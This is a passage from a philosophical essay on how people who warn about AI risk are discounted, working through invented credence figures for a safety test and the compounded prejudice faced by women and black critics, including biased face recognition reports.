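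A hearer's actions will depend more on her credence than on whether she has formed a belief. Suppose, with invented figures, that running a safety test loses 1 unit of value and, if a catastrophe is coming, has a one in ten chance of preventing a loss of 1,000. The test is worth running if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. A sceptical hearer who weighs the warners' evidence ends at 6% and supports the test. One who gives it no weight because it comes from doomsayers stays at 0.7% and opposes it. If the test lost 10 units instead, perhaps because it delayed a useful drug, it would be worth running only above 10%, and both hearers should oppose it. With the 1-unit test, treating the warner unfairly changes the decision, which matters more than the insult to him.

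The loss from a real catastrophe would be more than 1,000 times the price of a test, and some people would raise their estimate of that loss until any precaution seemed worthwhile. A larger loss doesn't make the warner more credible, but it makes small differences in credence matter more, which is a reason to be careful not to trust the warner too much or too little.

### AI critics who also face racism or sexism

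Some people who are discounted for what they say about AI are also women, black, or both. Gendler's original problem can apply to them directly because of their race or sex, without any analogy.

Suppose an AI company holds a reception for 200 engineers, of whom 20 are women, and 50 communications staff, of whom 30 are women. Of these employees, 60% of the women and 10% of the men work in communications. If a woman tells a guest that the company's latest model frightens her, he may take her for a nervous layperson, whereas he would have taken a man who said the same thing for an engineer. All four conditions could hold: the statistic is accurate, unfair treatment may have helped to produce it, the guest may dislike thinking this way, and the woman loses credibility that a man would have kept. The guest can repair this by asking what she does, but only if he thinks to ask.

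Once he knows that she is an engineer, the figures for the room are no longer evidence about her expertise. Any further discount because she is a woman is ordinary sexism, and it can combine with the discount for being a doomer. Suppose her evidence deserves a likelihood ratio of 10 and he starts at 1%. He should end at 9%. If he halves the ratio because she is a doomer, he ends at 5%. If he halves it again because she is a woman, he ends at 2.5%, and this second reduction is unjustified even if the first is justified.

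Sexism and racism are harder to detect when the person they target also warns about AI. Gendler draws on research into aversive racism, the attitude of people who sincerely support equality but have absorbed negative associations. Such people seldom discriminate openly, but are more likely to discriminate when something else could explain their behaviour. Saying that they don't listen to "doomers" gives them a socially acceptable explanation. One check is whether the same hearer dismisses white men who say the same things. A more systematic check would copy a well-known hiring study, in which identical CVs led to fewer interviews under names such as Jamal and Lakisha than under names such as Emily and Greg. Researchers could put different names on the same essay about AI risk and ask readers how credible they found its author.

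Critics who warn about other harms from AI may also face prejudice against the content of their warnings. Suppose an engineer reports that a face recognition system often misidentifies black people. A manager who thinks black people complain too much might dismiss the report even if the engineer is a white man, and this would be a central case of what Dembroff and Whitcomb call content-focused injustice. A black engineer could face both that prejudice and a prejudice against herself. The manager might also make sure that no such report ever reached him, for example by never having the system tested on black faces. Dembroff and Whitcomb call this preemptive injustice, and illustrate it with a series of lectures on women's history that the historian Keith Thomas gave at Oxford in the 1950s. About half a dozen students came, while several hundred came to his lectures on Aristotle, Hobbes and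 Rousseau.

Eminent extinction warners can unintentionally make matters worse for these critics. Airtime is limited, whether or not credibility is too, as Lackey thinks it can be. If a news programme has room for one guest on the dangers of AI and always chooses the famous man who built it, the engineer with the face recognition results doesn't get to speak, even if some of the audience call him a doomer.
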